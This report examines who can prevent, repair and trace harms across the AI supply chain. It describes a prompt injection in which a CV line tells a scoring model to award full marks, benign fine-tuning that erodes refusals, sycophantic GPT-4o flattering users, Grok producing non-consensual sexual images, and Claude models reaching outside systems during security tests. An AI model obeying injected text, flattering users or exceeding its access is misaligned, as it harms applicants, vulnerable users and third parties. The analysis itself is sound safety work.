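| Level | Who sets the rules | What an application developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
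| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | Nothing |
| Developer | The developer, with some defaults from OpenAI | Give instructions, and explicitly replace the defaults |
| User | The user, with some defaults from OpenAI | Explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Replace them explicitly, or just by setting a different context |

Root rules mostly forbid things, such as contributing to catastrophes or breaking the law. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as it can at the guideline level. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar balance in the new version, where most rules are defaults and firm limits apply only where people need protection. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a developer can't treat even a root rule as a guarantee.

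OpenAI makes some promises only for its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, such as easy access to trustworthy information that matters for people's safety. It encourages application developers to provide this access too but does not require it, because doing so may not suit every product. If someone mentions chest pain to a shop's chatbot, whether they get safety information therefore depends partly on whether the shop's developer thought of that case.

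OpenAI says it gives developers broad latitude because those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot whose users can go elsewhere, but much weaker for the interview tool, where the employer is the customer and the applicant has no say in which tool is used. Competition might even favour a stricter tool if employers want a shorter list of candidates.

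### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

A developer can also change a model's behaviour by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless examples from ordinary instruction-following datasets made it answer requests it would previously have refused.

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, found the same problem in three models that take speech as input and answer questions about it. They fine-tuned the models on harmless spoken questions and answers, as a well-meaning user might to improve performance on a particular kind of audio. They played each model two sets of harmful requests in a synthetic voice, and used another model to judge whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers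 before and after fine-tuning on random selections from one of their datasets.

| Model | Set of harmful requests | Before | A quarter of the data | Half of the data | Three quarters of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | AdvBench | 4.62 | 5.38 | 2.88 | 32.69 |
| Kimi-Audio | SafetyBench | 14.16 | 12.78 | 12.46 | 25.45 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | AdvBench | 7.69 | 13.85 | 18.27 | 24.62 |
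| Audio Flamingo 3 | SafetyBench | 11.71 | 19.60 | 21.83 | 24.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AdvBench | 0.19 | 5.19 | 12.31 | 10.96 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SafetyBench | 3.41 | 19.28 | 22.36 | 21.94 |

Harmful answers became more common in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The three exceptions were all small decreases in Kimi-Audio, which gave harmful answers much more often once it was fine-tuned on three quarters of the data. A developer who saw no damage in a small trial with that model and then fine-tuned it on the full dataset would have been badly misled.

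The datasets covered a range of accents and speaking styles. This matters for the interview company, which might fine-tune a voice model on more varied speech so that it understands every applicant equally well. That fine-tuning could make the tool fairer but less safe, and a test of transcription accuracy would show the improvement but not the loss of safety.

The cause seems to be how the models learned to refuse. In these audio models, fine-tuning left the part that converts sound into numbers unchanged, so the damage must have occurred in the language model behind it. Roh and colleagues found that the models still detected harmful content internally but no longer acted on it. The language model had learned to refuse from written requests, with no further refusal training on speech. They believe that text models instead lose both the detection and the refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly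 Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that refusals weaken, but a simple classifier can still pick out harmful requests from the model's internal activity. If that holds widely, developers who run a model themselves could use such a classifier to catch requests that the model no longer refuses.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises two further explanations from other researchers. Safety training may mostly affect the opening words of an answer and a small share of the model's parameters. Pretraining involves far more data than safety training, so a model may drift back towards its earlier behaviour when anything disturbs it. Both fit how quickly encyclopaedia text wore away the added safeguard in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

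Roh and colleagues report two remedies that reduced harmful answers to nearly zero: fine-tuning only on the harmless recordings that least resembled harmful requests, and adding a written safety instruction when the model was in use. Neither requires changing the model's design, so an application developer can use both. Adding the instruction takes almost no effort, but developers have to know they need it.

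They also have to test for the problem in the right way. Roh and colleagues warn that standard tests with written requests cannot detect this weakness in audio. A provider's safety results stop being reliable once a customer has fine-tuned the model, even if the customer had no interest in changing its safety. When fine-tuning happens on the provider's own servers, the provider could rerun its tests on the customised model. With open weights, nobody but the developer can do so. (Whether the law should put duties on those who modify models is a separate question.)

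### Whose job do engineers think it is?

All of these measures depend on someone at the developer deciding that it is their job to prevent the harm. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think it was within their power or responsibility to address the questions in responsible AI guidelines. They tended to see such work as the job of whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

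Widder and Nafus connect this with modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems possible, but it also gives the maker of a speech model a reason to see its use in job interviews as the customer's responsibility, and the interview company a reason to see dialect errors as the supplier's. Twenty-seven interviews can't establish how common this attitude is, but the engineers' view is very different from that of the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed, who assigned much of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models.

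Some engineers do feel responsible but still can't act. Davies and colleagues list financial insecurity, immigration status and workplace culture among the things that keep employees from pressing ethical concerns. They also report that internal studies at Facebook and Instagram found that simple changes to the recommendation algorithms could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health. The changes would also have reduced advertising revenue. The company shut down the teams behind the research and never adopted the changes at scale.

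The company in that case had full control of its product and good evidence about its users. An application developer usually has less of both, and may have competitors who skip the work. Davies and colleagues expect that if providers do nothing about bias, the developers who try hardest to correct it will have extra costs that less scrupulous rivals avoid. They think many developers would rather the provider dealt with it once for everyone.

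### When every part passes its own test

Even if both companies take responsibility and test their own parts thoroughly, the product can still cause harm through the way the parts work together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies all this as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the system files a formal report. The employee had only made a passing complaint, and no single component had obviously malfunctioned.

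A hypothetical example shows how a service can test well and still lead to this outcome. Suppose the staff send 10,000 messages a month, ten of them from people in a real crisis. The outside service recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is about 100 messages. It is right 99% of the time, but more than nine in ten of the people it flags are not in crisis. If a counsellor reads each flagged message, the extra work takes a few hours. If the system files a report automatically, about a hundred employees a month get a record they shouldn't have. The harm depends on how rare real crises are and on what happens after a message is flagged, and the maker of the service may not know either.

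OpenAI's hierarchy of instructions can fail in a similar way, between the developer's software and the model. Under the 2025 Spec, the model should give no authority to quoted text, so it should ignore a line in an applicant's CV that tells it to award full marks. But it treats unquoted text in the developer's message as coming from the developer. If the interview company's software pastes the CV into its instructions without marking it as a quotation, the model may treat the applicant's line as the developer's instruction, even though both the model and the software are working as designed. OpenAI evidently takes manipulation by third parties seriously, since Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 Spec lists it as a separate category of risk.

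Neumann and Singh find that most current tests would miss such problems. Tests of a foundation model usually leave out the product, and studies of a single component tend to hold everything else constant. Tests of the whole product may reveal a problem but often can't show which combination of parts caused it. Publishing the model's weights helps only a little, because the software around the model can remain hidden. Products that let a model choose its own tools are even harder to test, because the set of components can change from one request to the next.

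They call for methods that follow data from one component to the next and measure the combined effect. An application developer can do part of this alone by recording what each component receives and returns, then changing one component at a time and checking the final result. It usually can't record what happens inside a supplier's service. Suppliers have some good reasons to keep those details private. Neumann and Singh point out that publishing a system's safety instructions could help someone design an attack on it.

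## After harm, who can repair the model or the product?

When a product harms people despite testing, the companies behind it have to decide what to change first. Retraining the model may be the most thorough repair, but it can take months, and people keep using the product in the meantime. Companies therefore tend to start with a quick fix, such as new instructions or a filter, which leaves the underlying fault in place. Their options depend on whether they control the model's weights, the servers it runs on, or only the product.

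### Fast repairs and thorough ones

The table lists the main repairs, roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are estimates for a company that already knows what went wrong. Finding the cause can take far longer than the repair.

| Repair | Who can do it | How fast | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Application developer; provider, in products it runs itself | Minutes to hours | The model's underlying tendency |
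| Suspend a feature | Application developer or deployer | Minutes to hours | Other products that use the same model |
| Suspend a customer | Provider or hosting service that runs the model | Hours | The customer can move to another model |
| Add a filter | Provider or application developer | Hours to weeks | Requests nobody foresaw, and routes to the model that bypass the filter |
| Return to an earlier version | Provider; application developer, if it can still get the old version | Hours to days | The old version's own faults |
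| Switch to another provider | Application developer | Days to months, with testing | The old model's other customers, and any faults in the new model |
| Edit the weights, or "unlearn" | Whoever holds the weights | Days to weeks | Knowledge that the edit hides without removing |
| Withdraw the model | Provider or hosting service, for copies on its own servers | Hours in an emergency, months with notice to customers | Copies that others have downloaded |
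| Retrain | Provider; application developer, by fine-tuning | Days for fine-tuning, months for new pretraining | Products that stay on the old version |
| Redo decisions, or delete published output | Deployer, or the platform that carries the output | Days to months | Lost time, saved copies, and people nobody can trace |

A filter on the provider's servers covers every product that sends requests there, while a developer's filter covers one product. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that most closed models come with some built-in protection of this kind. Developers who use open models have to find and connect their own filters, and the available tools often don't work together.

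Returning to an earlier version is quick only if that version is still available. The provider of a closed model decides how long to keep old versions, so an application developer may have nothing to return to. A developer that runs open weights can keep its own copy, but if it fine-tuned the newer version, it may have to repeat that work on the older one. It should then repeat its safety tests too, because fine-tuning on harmless data made the audio models in Roh and colleagues' experiments more likely to answer harmful requests.

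Suspending a customer makes sense when the customer is at fault. If the interview company ignored repeated complaints about dialects, the speech firm could suspend its access, and the automatic scores would stop the same day. But employers would lose a tool they rely on, and the interview company might return a month later with a different speech model that made the same errors.

Only the last repair in the table helps an applicant who has already lost out on a job. To make it, the company needs the recording, the transcript, the score, and the version of the speech model in use that day, so it must have started keeping these records before anything went wrong. Without the version number, the company can't tell which interviews went through the faulty model, and has to redo all of them or none. Keeping recordings also creates a privacy risk, and the new score may still arrive after the employer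 has filled the job.

### Does unlearning remove what it targets?

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it behaves as though it had never learned something, such as a person's address or a method for growing a pathogen. Removing the material from the training data and pretraining again is the surest way to get this result, but unlearning aims for it with far less computing power. Some methods train the model to make its old answers less likely, and others disrupt its internal activity when the subject comes up.

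Evidence from 2025 suggests that safeguards added after pretraining can hide knowledge without removing it. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text wore away one such safeguard. Fine-tuning on the same text did not give hazardous knowledge to models that had never been trained on hazardous material, so the knowledge behind the safeguard was almost certainly still in the weights.

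That experiment covered one subject and models of modest size, so other methods may do better. But the result suggests that repairing a released model this way is unreliable, because an application developer could undo the repair by accident.

It is harder to say whether unlearned bias comes back. When Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned their debiased models, the models seemed to lose most of the improvement. The stereotypes may have returned, or the applications may have learned new bias from the fine-tuning examples.

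Unlearning can also create a new fault, such as the overcorrection that Arzaghi and colleagues saw with a standard method. A provider under pressure after an incident could easily miss the new fault if it checked only whether the original problem was fixed.

Post-training seemed to leave stereotypes in much the same form inside the models that Yahia and colleagues (2026) studied, which may explain why late repairs are fragile. Unlearning may be just as shallow, though they did not test it.

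A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers may accept unlearning that hides knowledge without removing it, since nobody can retrain the model without the provider's help. It must still test for the old problem after every update and after any fine-tuning it sells to customers. If the weights are open, other people can retrain the model on their own, and the provider cannot test their versions. In either case, a chatbot that can search the web may find unlearned material again, just as it can find filtered material.

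### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI used two of the faster repairs on ChatGPT after an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example first reported by Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

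The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores used in training to make some answers more likely than others. People often reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

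OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, though people can be expected to like a model that flatters them. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

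The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's messages, to reduce the harm quickly while it prepared to restore the previous version. It began restoring that version on Monday and took about 24 hours, to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday 29 April, The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day. Rollout and repair together took about five days.

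Five days is fast, but restoring the old version was only a partial fix. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the earlier model was probably somewhat sycophantic too. Users also lost whatever was good in the update.

The rollback did nothing for people who had already acted on a bad answer. OpenAI's account of its response covers the new instructions, the rollback and plans for better testing, but mentions no attempt to find or warn those people. Finding them would have been hard, since a flattering reply looks much like a kind one unless somebody reads the whole conversation. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. It also planned trials in which volunteers could try some models early and comment on them.

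### Grok and the sexualised images

At the start of 2026, xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, ran the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph of a real person, and Grok would post the result publicly. One corporate group was therefore the model provider, the application developer, the deployer and the operator of the platform that spread the output.

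Demand for these edits rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk, who controls the group, shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

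The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, studied a slightly longer period and included men and children. It estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made just over three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. It projected the figure for children from 101 images, so chance alone could make that figure about a fifth too high or too low. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, so its estimate does not show how many of the images were illegal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, nevertheless describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material.

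The company tightened access in steps. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, and X first responded to the scandal by warning users that it would punish them for making illegal content. On 8 January, X restricted image creation to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of images. In theory, it also made offenders easier to identify, but Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods.

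On 14 January, X announced that nobody could use Grok's public account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the change reportedly did not cover the Grok assistant within X. The next morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear. The public account mostly stopped producing bikini images but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to produce sexual content in private. In a think tank's mid-January analysis, reported by Desmarais (2026) for Euronews, the overwhelming majority of the content users made with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity.

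*Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, in The Independent, describes how Reuters tested the new limits. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. The fall may reflect a repair, but it is small enough to be chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so developers could clearly build a model that declined them.

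None of these restrictions removed images Grok had already made. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even when X took down a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

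Governments acted at different speeds. Indonesia and Malaysia announced temporary bans on Grok within days of the scandal, and the Philippines also blocked it temporarily. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its new limits. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but said its investigation would continue. California's attorney general ordered X and Grok to stop producing explicit images of people without their consent. On 26 January, the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

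The investigations have taken much longer than the bans. In October, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported that Ofcom had disclosed further restrictions on Grok and had only just begun deciding whether X met its legal duties. In early December, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the Commission's case.

Virginia and Oregon sued the Musk companies on 23 November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. If so, the company could have fixed part of the problem in minutes by editing them. The company says it acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It imposed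 a first limit within three days of Ofcom's contact, but the feature stayed on for anyone who paid, which Virginia says just made the images profitable.

### If the companies had been separate

If OpenAI had only supplied GPT-4o and another company had run ChatGPT, that company could still have changed its own instructions on Sunday night, but it could not have restored the old model unless OpenAI had kept it available. OpenAI would also have needed someone to report the problem, since the complaints and thumbs-up data would have belonged to the other company. If hundreds of products had used the same model, each developer might have seen only a few strange conversations and blamed its own instructions. These obstacles would have made a repair in five days much less likely.

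If the model provider and the application developer had been separate, a cautious developer might have tested the flattering update and kept its users on the old version. François and colleagues similarly argue that, with open systems, developers who control their own safety tools can better handle unexpected changes to a model.

The Grok case is different because the same group owned X and provided the model, so it could make every repair itself. On X, it could turn off the public account's image feature and delete the posts. It could also make the model refuse such requests, which would have covered the public account, the assistant, the app and the website. If the companies had been separate, X could not have changed the model or the app, and xAI could not have deleted anything from X. Yet the group mostly restricted the public account, and people kept using the other routes.

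The group controlled the whole chain and could therefore make a full repair, but it also had to be willing to do so. X's head of product wrote on 6 January that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. The two states allege that executives chose weak safeguards to win market share. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that they also accuse X of amplifying the images by circulating them to millions of people. No court has tested these claims yet.

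An independent provider might have suspended X as a customer to protect its reputation or its other business. An independent social network might have dropped a tool that was generating undressed images of its users. Because both belonged to the same group, outside pressure had to come from victims, journalists and governments. Outsiders also had little official information. Vergnolle found that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports under European law. These are guesses about two unusual cases, but they suggest that combining the roles speeds up repairs a company wants to make, while leaving no independent provider or developer to press it when it is unwilling.

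### When nobody can recall the weights

OpenAI and xAI could make all these changes because the models ran on servers they controlled. xAI has also published the weights of two older Grok language models. If it had published its image model too, January's restrictions would not have affected the copies on other people's computers. Anyone could have kept making the same pictures, and xAI would not have known how many.

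A provider of open weights can release a corrected version and ask people to switch. It can also change the licence to forbid further use, but Partnership on AI points out that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence. A licence is also unlikely to stop someone who makes illegal images. The provider can't monitor use on other people's machines, so it has to look for signs of problems on public forums and social media.

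Other parties then have to do what the provider cannot. Partnership on AI mapped these parties in 2024, using sexual images made without consent as an example. Before release, the provider can screen the training data, and it or a model adapter can add filters. After release, hosting services can act against models tailored to produce such images, application developers can detect the images and give users a way to report them, and social networks can limit their spread. None of these parties controls the whole chain, unlike the Musk group, which controlled it for Grok.

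Among Partnership on AI's examples of hosting services, GitHub shares model components, Civitai lets people run models on its site, and Hugging Face does both. A host that runs a model can monitor requests and block users, much like an application developer. A host that only offers downloads cannot track how a model is used after it is downloaded, but it can respond to reports by removing the model, making it harder to find, or suspending the account that uploaded it. Because hosts enforce their rules through user accounts, they have more power over people who upload models than over people who download them.

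Removing a model still helps, because many people will not search for a copy elsewhere. How much it helps depends on how many people run models on their own machines, which Partnership on AI considered unclear in 2024. If most people prefer a hosted version because they lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves, a few hosts could stop a large share of the misuse, though they could do little about a determined minority with saved copies.

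Hosts could also check that a model's documentation is complete and that someone has tested the model for safety before listing it. Partnership on AI warns that such checks would slow down legitimate work, because developers often revise models in quick succession, and that a host that approves every upload may start to look like a publisher. There are also too many models for staff to examine by hand. François and colleagues report that Hugging Face had 160,000 repositories for generative AI models in January 2023 and 1.57 million by November 2024. A host would need to automate its checks or rely heavily on complaints.

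The map records what workshop participants thought each party could or should do, not how promptly hosts remove harmful models or how often the same models reappear under new names.

Open weights do make some repairs easier. A developer with its own copy of the model can keep using a version that works, whatever the provider does next. It can also fine-tune the model without waiting for the provider, and add a published filter such as Meta's Llama Guard. An update that made the model more flattering, like OpenAI's, would reach the developer's users only if the developer installed it. But corrections also have to be installed, so a careless developer can go on using a faulty model for years after the provider has fixed it.

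When the provider, the hosts and the developers can do no more, the authorities can still pursue the person who misused the model. In Britain, a recent law makes it a crime to create or request intimate images of someone without their consent, as Crowell & Moring explains. The law applies whether the image came from Grok or from a model downloaded to a laptop. But the police first have to find whoever made the image, and with a downloaded model, there may be no company with a record of the request.

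## How does news of a harm reach the party able to fix it?

The model provider is often the last to learn of a fault. In 2021, complaints had no established route to providers. Several channels have opened since, but most serve researchers, journalists and governments. Someone who loses a job because of a faulty transcript, for example, still depends on several companies, one after another, to pass the complaint on.

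### Where a complaint can stop

Suppose an applicant says "I managed a team of six" in a recorded interview, and the speech model transcribes this as "I damaged a team of six". The scoring program gives the answer a low mark, and the employer sends a standard rejection.

The applicant has to suspect an error before complaining, and a standard rejection gives no hint of one. Even an applicant who blames the software probably knows only the employer's name, and perhaps the interview company's, because the speech firm's name may not appear anywhere. So the complaint goes to the employer, where a recruiter opens the transcript and sees nothing wrong with a low score for a strange answer.

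If the recruiter forwards the complaint anyway, the interview company has to work out which part of its product failed. Many of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed saw preventing harm as a job for someone else in the supply chain, and staff who handle complaints may feel the same. Contacting the speech firm also means sending it a recording of an identifiable person, who may not have agreed to that.

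The losses multiply from step to step. Suppose the speech model's errors give 1,000 applicants unfair scores. If one in ten complains, employers forward one in five of those complaints, and the interview company forwards one in ten of what it receives, the speech firm hears of two cases, which it could easily attribute to noisy recordings.

The provider then has to reproduce the fault, which requires the exact input, the model version, the settings, and any instructions that the developer's software added. Without these, its engineers may get a good answer and close the case. Even with them, they may get a good answer by luck, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 50 attempts, an engineer who tries the question ten times has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of never seeing the problem. The engineer would need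 about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Neumann and Singh point out that each organisation typically sees only the components it manages, and that usually nobody can observe all of them working together. Complaints can still reach the company able to fix the problem if the companies prepare for them. For example, the interview company could give every rejection a reference number linked to its records of the interview. An applicant could then complain without knowing which company supplied which component.

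### Is the fault in the model or the application?

The simplest way to locate a fault is to change only one part of the product and see whether the harm goes away. Suppose the interview company collects recordings from 1,000 speakers of African American English, all of whom experienced recruiters think should pass. The current tool fails 120 of them. The company first runs the same recordings through a different speech model and keeps its scoring program. Then it restores the original speech model and changes the scoring program. Finally, it changes both.

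The table shows how many applicants each combination wrongly fails. All the numbers are invented, and each of the last four columns describes a different possible situation.

| Scoring program | Speech model | Fault in the model | Fault in the application | Harm needs both parts | Two separate faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Current | New | 30 | 115 | 30 | 115 |
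| New | Current | 115 | 30 | 30 | 115 |
| New | New | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Replacing whichever part is at fault, the speech model or the application's scoring program, prevents most of the wrongful failures, while replacing the other part prevents hardly any.

The harm might depend on both parts if the speech model leaves out small words such as "is" and the scoring program deducts marks for incomplete sentences. Replacing both parts cuts the number of applicants who fail from 120 to 25, a drop of 95. If only one part is replaced, whichever it is, 5 more people fail than if both are. The other 85 people (95 − 5 − 5) fail only because the two current parts are used together.

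In that situation, wrongful failures fall from 120 to 30 whether the interview company changes the speech model or the speech firm changes the scoring program, so each company can honestly conclude that the other caused them. But either one could fix most of the problem, so it makes sense for the one that can do so more cheaply to go first.

Two separate faults produce the opposite confusion. For example, the speech model might garble certain applicants' answers while the scoring program marks the same people down for pausing. Either fault is enough to fail them, so replacing only one part barely helps, and neither appears to be the cause. The problem shows up only in the fourth combination, with both parts replaced.

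The interview company can run all four tests because it can buy access to another speech model. The speech firm usually can't because it doesn't have the scoring program, and the employer has neither the program nor the speech model. Another speech model also has its own faults, so a careful human transcript is a better comparison. Differences as small as 5 in 1,000 may be due to chance.

Some products are harder to take apart. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison to blended soup, from which a cook can't remove one ingredient the way they could from a salad. If a model calls a search tool, reads the results, and decides what to search for next, replacing the model also changes what the search tool receives and returns.

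A company that makes both the model and the product can check both for the cause of a problem. In April 2026, Anthropic attributed a drop in the quality of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to changes in the product around the model, according to a news item in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026). The symptoms included poor reasoning, repetition and forgetfulness, which a user would naturally blame on the model. An independent developer who saw the same symptoms might have spent weeks reporting them to the model provider when the fault was in the developer's own product.

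Some incidents at Anthropic also depended on both the test setup and the model's behaviour. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude could not have reached those systems without the connection, though the tests might still have ended harmlessly if the model had been more suspicious.

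### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Once a provider knows its model is at fault, it may want to find the training data responsible. Researchers have two main ways to look for it.

One way to look for the source of a model's answer is to search its training data for matching text. Liu and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI built *OLMoTrace*, which finds passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds. If a chatbot has printed someone's home address, the provider can use this kind of search to find the pages that contain the address and remove them before the next training run. But a match does not prove that the model got its answer from that page, and the search misses documents that express the same idea in other words.

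The other is to estimate each document's effect on the answer. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang adapted an older statistical method for this purpose. The method asks how an answer would change if one training document, *d*, had counted slightly more during training:

Change in f ≈ −ε ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

Here f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer, θ stands for the model's parameters, L(d, θ) is the model's error on the document, and ε is the small extra weight. ∇ means the rate of change as each parameter varies, and H describes how the total training error curves around the current parameters. A large positive result suggests that the document made the answer more likely.

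For a model with billions of parameters, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents. In the larger models, the most influential documents tended to share the answer's ideas but often not its wording, so a text search would have missed them.

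A provider should treat these estimates as leads to investigate, not as proof. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared such estimates with the results of actual retraining and found them fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. This kind of search is particularly ill-suited to bias. If stereotypes follow how often words occur together across the whole training text, as Yahia and colleagues found, there may be no short list of documents responsible for them.

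Both methods also require the training data. Anyone can trace answers with OLMoTrace because the Allen Institute publishes the data behind its models. For most commercial models, only the provider has the data needed to try either method, so the interview company could locate the fault in the speech model and still not know what caused it.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms that have already come to light. It groups news reports about the same event into a numbered incident, and its numbering had passed 1,600 by late 2026. It also lists each company's incidents by whether the company was the developer, the deployer or both, which can help a provider find harms it could miss by monitoring only its own products. For example, the database lists a company as developer in an incident involving at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating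 disorders, self-harm and sexualised minors.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically sorts news stories, separating incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which harm is plausible. It classed the story about Claude Code's quality as neither, because no harm had occurred or seemed likely. That is reasonable for a catalogue of harms, but it means the catalogue can omit early warnings.

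An AI model writes the monitor's summaries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the break-ins during security tests to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic agreed that the environments were misconfigured but also examined how its models had behaved. Someone who read only the summary might think that changing the network settings had solved the whole problem.

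Both collections depend heavily on news coverage. The AI Incident Database has sixteen reports on one break-in during a security test, but a rejected job applicant is unlikely to make the news. The number of entries therefore reflects what journalists noticed more than how often a harm happens. Publishing an entry also doesn't send it to anyone, so a provider has to search the collections to find it.

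### Reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers often find faults before the public does, but they may not know where to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy based on software security, where companies have handled reports from outsiders for decades. Researchers would describe each flaw on a standard form, so that providers can reproduce it and judge its urgency. Providers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Without that promise, a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will produce something dangerous may be breaking its terms of use.

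They also call for a shared system to pass each report to everyone it might affect. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on a competitor's model too, and every application developer that uses either model may need to know. A direct message to one provider would not reach all these parties, but a central office could pass on the warning without each researcher having to guess who should receive it.

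A standard form would also help the interview company, which could use it to report a dialect problem to the speech firm and include the recordings and version numbers the firm needs. But the scheme relies on someone knowing how to write a good report. An applicant who knows only that the interview went well and the score was low would need help from the employer, the interview company, or perhaps an advice organisation.

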